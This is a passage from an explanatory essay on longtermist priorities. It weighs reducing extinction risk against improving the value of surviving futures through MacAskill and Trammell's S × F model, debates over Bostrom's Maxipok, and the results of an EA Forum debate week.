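Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of winning 10,000 units of resources, and the loser gets 1. If both value every tenfold increase equally, this gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, which is halfway between 1 and 10,000 in orders of magnitude. Both should therefore greatly prefer an equal split, which would give each about 5,000. But they have to agree before either is too confident of winning, because a side with more than about a 92% chance would rather gamble. Even an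 equal split would leave room for minority values only if at least one of the governments let its citizens own or decide something.

The need for dispersed power may have one exception. A large enough universe may contain many beings who make decisions much as a dictator on Earth does but want different things for themselves. If the dictator chose to create something they all valued, that would be evidence that the others were doing the same. Forethought thinks this reasoning, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, could lead even a selfish dictator to fund shared goods. But it would persuade only a dictator who accepted a controversial theory of rational choice.

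Agreements also have to hold once one side becomes strong enough to break them. Forethought suggests that rival powers could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win through a single betrayal, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to enforce the terms. Nobody has tested such a system, and one side might develop a decisive technology in secret. Forethought is unsure whether such an agreement is possible, but is more hopeful than not.

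Deals among ordinary people have a different problem, which is that each person may let others pay for a good they all want. Superintelligent AI could find good trades easily and write unbreakable contracts, but it might not prevent this. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs will fail if one person refuses. If it needs only 90% of people to sign, each person can hope to be in the other 10%. People might even change their own values to stop wanting the good, so that nobody asks them to pay for it. Forethought therefore favors governments that can tax people to fund shared goods.

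A government with that much power could also stop minorities from getting what they want. Most rich countries ban the sale of MDMA and psychedelics, which a minority values highly and may do little social harm by using. A future majority might similarly outlaw artificial bliss or forbid anyone to settle distant galaxies. If the altruists' best future required artificial bliss or distant settlements, owning a tenth of the galaxies would do them little good.

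Altruists could get better terms by trading early. Many people would now be satisfied with goods that will soon be cheap, but once they are extremely rich, they may want galaxies for themselves. However, altruists might not yet know the best use of a galaxy, and early sellers might regret the deal. In the 1990s, Russia gave all its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became enormously rich.

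To limit such mistakes, Forethought suggests that society could let people commit only a fraction of their future resources, perhaps 10%. This limit would also leave less for altruists to buy. In the example with N at 100, if people without linear preferences could sell only 10% of their distant galaxies, the altruists would add 0.9% of all distant galaxies to the 1% they started with, ending up with about 1.9% instead of 10%.

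## What a low fraction would imply for priorities

Trade between moral views might raise F, but on a linear view F could easily still be 10% or less. People who want to improve the long-run future would then have to decide whether to work on making survival more likely, for example by preventing an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover, or on improving the futures in which humanity survives.

### How much a point of each is worth

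In the two-factor model, expected value is roughly S × F, so the gain from raising one factor depends on the size of the other. MacAskill and Trammell use an S of 80% and an F of 10% as an example. Raising F by one percentage point then adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 to expected value, while raising S by one point adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The increase in F adds 8 times as much because an extra point of survival adds only a 1% chance of a future worth 10% of the best achievable one.

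They prefer to compare the effects of cutting what remains of each problem by the same percentage. In the example, the risk of non-survival is 20% and F is 90 points below its ceiling. Cutting the risk by 1% of its size raises S by 0.2 points, which adds 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002. Cutting the shortfall in F by 1% of its size raises F by 0.9 points, which adds 0.8 × 0.009 = 0.0072, or 36 times as much.

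The table repeats both calculations for the range of values they consider reasonable.

| S | F | Gain from cutting the risk by 1% | Gain from cutting the shortfall by 1% | Ratio | Ratio for one point of each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 65% | 50% | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 | 8 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 | 19 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 | 99 |

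MacAskill and Trammell settle on a ratio of about 100. The largest ratios arise partly because hardly any risk is left to remove. In the last row, cutting the risk by 1% raises S by only a hundredth of a point. The comparison is fair only if removing 1% of a small risk takes about as much effort as removing 1% of a huge shortfall.

Both ratios are above 1 only if F is lower than S. Someone who shares Soares's optimism and puts F at 95%, with S still at 80%, would gain 0.0019 from cutting the risk and 0.0004 from cutting the shortfall, so non-survival would be nearly five times as large a problem. If S and F were both 10%, the two problems would be equally large. If F is negative, only raising F helps.

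### Neglect

The value of working on a problem depends on its scale, how much effort already goes into it, and how much progress more effort would bring. MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on F is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel. Taken literally, even if work on F were only 10 times as neglected and 100 times less tractable, a ratio of 100 for scale would make it ten times as valuable as work on survival. They claim only that it is "at least in the same ballpark of priority". This caution seems right, since all the numbers are guesses and they are least sure of the one for tractability.

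They think survival will get more attention because people already want to live. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, for about 340 million people, cutting the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points would be worth 0.001 × 340 million × $10 million = $3.4 trillion. Clear evidence of danger could lead people to act on some of this desire to survive, but hardly anyone would pay to ensure that civilization uses distant galaxies well. In the online discussion he hosted, Tremlett doubted that the $10 million figure means much here, because officials designed it for far smaller trade-offs.

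Tyler John suggested in the same discussion that, put cynically, efforts to improve the long-term future are power grabs by people with particular values. Many people already compete for power, so this work may be less neglected than it looks. John thought the most neglected changes would be those that shift power only in the distant future, because few of the people competing for power today care who will hold it then.

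### Which worlds need saving

MacAskill and Trammell also argue that a prevented catastrophe is evidence about the world that survives. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. If it is badly run, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%.

If you learn that a catastrophe would have happened had you not prevented it, the probability that the world is badly run rises from 50% to 0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.02) = 95%. Expected F is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe was worth only about a fifth of what it seemed.

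The drop is slightly larger if F is strictly an average over surviving futures, because the well-run world survives more often and F therefore starts at about 12% instead of 10%. But the size of the drop depends heavily on how strongly risk is correlated with bad government. With risks of 15% and 25% instead of 2% and 38%, expected F would fall only to about 7.8%.

The correlation could also run the other way. If computation can be used far more efficiently than it is now, AI could improve suddenly and be harder to control, but the same amount of computation could also support much more value. Survival would then be most valuable in the worlds at greatest risk. MacAskill and Trammell find this argument less convincing but consider the question debatable.

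### Bostrom's rule and the reply to it

Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that anyone trying to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule makes sense if Dichotomy is true, because then all that matters is which of the two clusters civilization ends up in.

MacAskill and Assadi argue against the rule in *Beyond Existential Risk* by splitting the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future in that case. The label x stands for the action and b for a baseline in which people waste the time or money:

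gain = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

They call the part before the plus sign existential impact and the part after it trajectory impact.

In their example, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but it would also make society permanently less diverse and more authoritarian, lowering the value of civilization by 5% at all future times. If a future in which civilization survives without this government is worth 100, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Expected value falls from 99 to 95, yet someone following Maxipok would choose the world government, because only the risk counts under that principle.

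The government would be worth having if the original risk were above 5%, whatever F is, because the loss is a percentage of what civilization would otherwise achieve. So following Maxipok can be a mistake even if F is high. A low F is another reason to look beyond survival, since K then has much more room to rise. MacAskill and Assadi suggest working on all "grand challenges", which they define as events where the surrounding decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%.

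One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, pointed out that Bostrom offered a rule of thumb, so a counterexample doesn't refute it. To replace the rule, critics would have to show that people do better by following another one. The same reader thought that most lock-ins that move us away from the best futures would make the future less than 10% as good, and so would count as existential catastrophes anyway.

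If that is right, the disagreement is partly about words. With F at 10%, losing nine-tenths of the value leaves 1%, which is above Forethought's 0.1-point limit. Forethought would therefore count the outcome as survival with a low F, while the reader would call it an existential catastrophe, but both would want to prevent it.

Another reader argued that survival is easier to cooperate on, because the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent. A third objection was that if a vast number of groups divide up space, their successes and failures will average out, and the average will be hard to influence. Surviving until the division would then matter most, though changing people's values beforehand could still shift the average.

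### Whether anyone can raise F

MacAskill and Trammell say that if their case fails, it probably fails on tractability. A single country or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research. But rights for AIs and rules for dividing space require laws, often international ones, and people who profit from owning digital minds may oppose those laws. Many of these questions will also arise late in the transition to advanced AI, when AI systems may do most of the research and earlier human work may prove irrelevant. New fields also take years to build. In August 2025, MacAskill and Trammell thought the work looked better if AI with general human-level abilities was at least three years away.

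One of their replies is that tractability rarely varies as much as scale or neglect. Suppose each doubling of effort typically solves 10% of a problem. For a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling solves 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. For a problem ten times more tractable, a single doubling solves nearly all of it. Few serious problems are that extreme in either direction. This reasoning works best where people can see their progress, but nobody can check whether a law will still be improving life in other galaxies a billion years from now.

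They put more weight on history. About a decade earlier, AI takeover and engineered pandemics had also seemed nearly impossible to work on, and MacAskill and Trammell were very skeptical. Then researchers found promising approaches and founded organizations to pursue them. People could similarly begin with small versions of the later questions, such as who may mine asteroids or what values current AI models should have. But AI takeover and engineered pandemics are favorable examples because work on them grew, and that growth doesn't show how much the work has reduced the risks.

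### Whether the effects would last

Mogensen objected in Tremlett's discussion that even a successful reform might not matter in the long run. Extinction is permanent, but values and institutions keep changing, so small improvements to them could easily disappear unless something locks them in.

MacAskill replied that lock-in this century, through AI-enforced institutions or the settling of star systems, is quite a bit more likely than extinction. A reform would then only have to last until a lock-in event and influence the result, rather than last forever by itself. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he had not thought about it much.

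MacAskill and Assadi add that the objection would not support Maxipok even if it were correct. If only extinction has lasting effects, people should care only about the survival of some civilization that began with humans. An AI takeover would not end such a civilization even if it killed every human, so the objection would also count against working on AI alignment.

A reader of *Against Maxipok* doubted that AI could keep its values fixed, because it would go on learning and new evidence might change the meaning of the concepts in its goals. An AI that sometimes acted at random might also escape lock-in by chance. Even a regime with only a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year has about a 50% chance of ending within 700,000 years, so a regime would have to be far more stable than that to be likely to last billions of years. But a much shorter-lived regime could still have permanent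 effects if it decided who settled other galaxies.

### Whether anyone knows which changes help

Lock-in would preserve mistakes as well as improvements. In the debate's *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett wrote that futures he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him today. He thought most moral views favor preventing extinction, and he had seen no other way of shaping the future with such wide support.

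Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, as in the earlier example, and a reform will raise F by one point if its supporters are right and lower it by one point if they are wrong. If they have a 60% chance of being right, the expected gain is 0.2 points of F, worth 0.0016. That is better than a guaranteed extra point of S, which is worth 0.001. If their chance of being right is below about 56%, the point of S is better. On a question like whether digital minds should vote, even 56% confidence may be hard to justify.

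People who are this unsure could try to postpone irreversible decisions. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests requiring governments to renew major treaties periodically and temporarily banning anyone from acquiring resources in space. Delay would give people time to discover mistakes, but if only careful countries obeyed the ban, the others could take those resources.

### How forum readers judged the question

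In March 2025, during its *Existential Choices Debate Week*, the EA Forum asked readers whether extra effort would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by improving the futures in which "we survive". The forum is a website for people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The week's highlights collection, *Best of*, showed the final vote as a picture without giving a number, but about two-thirds of the roughly 80 people who commented with a visible vote leaned toward improving the future.

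This is weak evidence that readers expected a low F. The commenters were not a random sample. Some chose improving the future because they feared it would be full of suffering, and others thought improving the future was more important but voted for preventing extinction because that seemed more tractable.

The definition of extinction also made the result harder to interpret. It covered all intelligent life from Earth, so humanity dying out would not count as extinction if AI survived. MacAskill warned that this definition counted most AI safety work as improving the future. Owen Cotton-Barratt voted for improving the future partly for this reason, while William Kiely ignored the definition and voted for preventing extinction.

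The definition of survival also affects the arithmetic. Suppose that 19 of the 20 percentage points of risk in the main example come from AI takeovers that would create almost nothing of value. If these takeovers count as survival, S rises to 99% and F falls to about 8%, since their product is still 0.08. The ratio then rises from 36 to about 1,100.

In *jackva's quick takes*, a forum user objected that few projects predictably affect only survival or only the quality of the future. Another participant thought work serving both aims probably does more to improve the future than work aimed at quality alone. MacAskill and Assadi's formula can measure both effects of a single project. For example, a treaty that raised S from 80% to 80.5% and F from 10% to 10.2% would have an existential impact of 0.0005 and a trajectory impact of about 0.0016.
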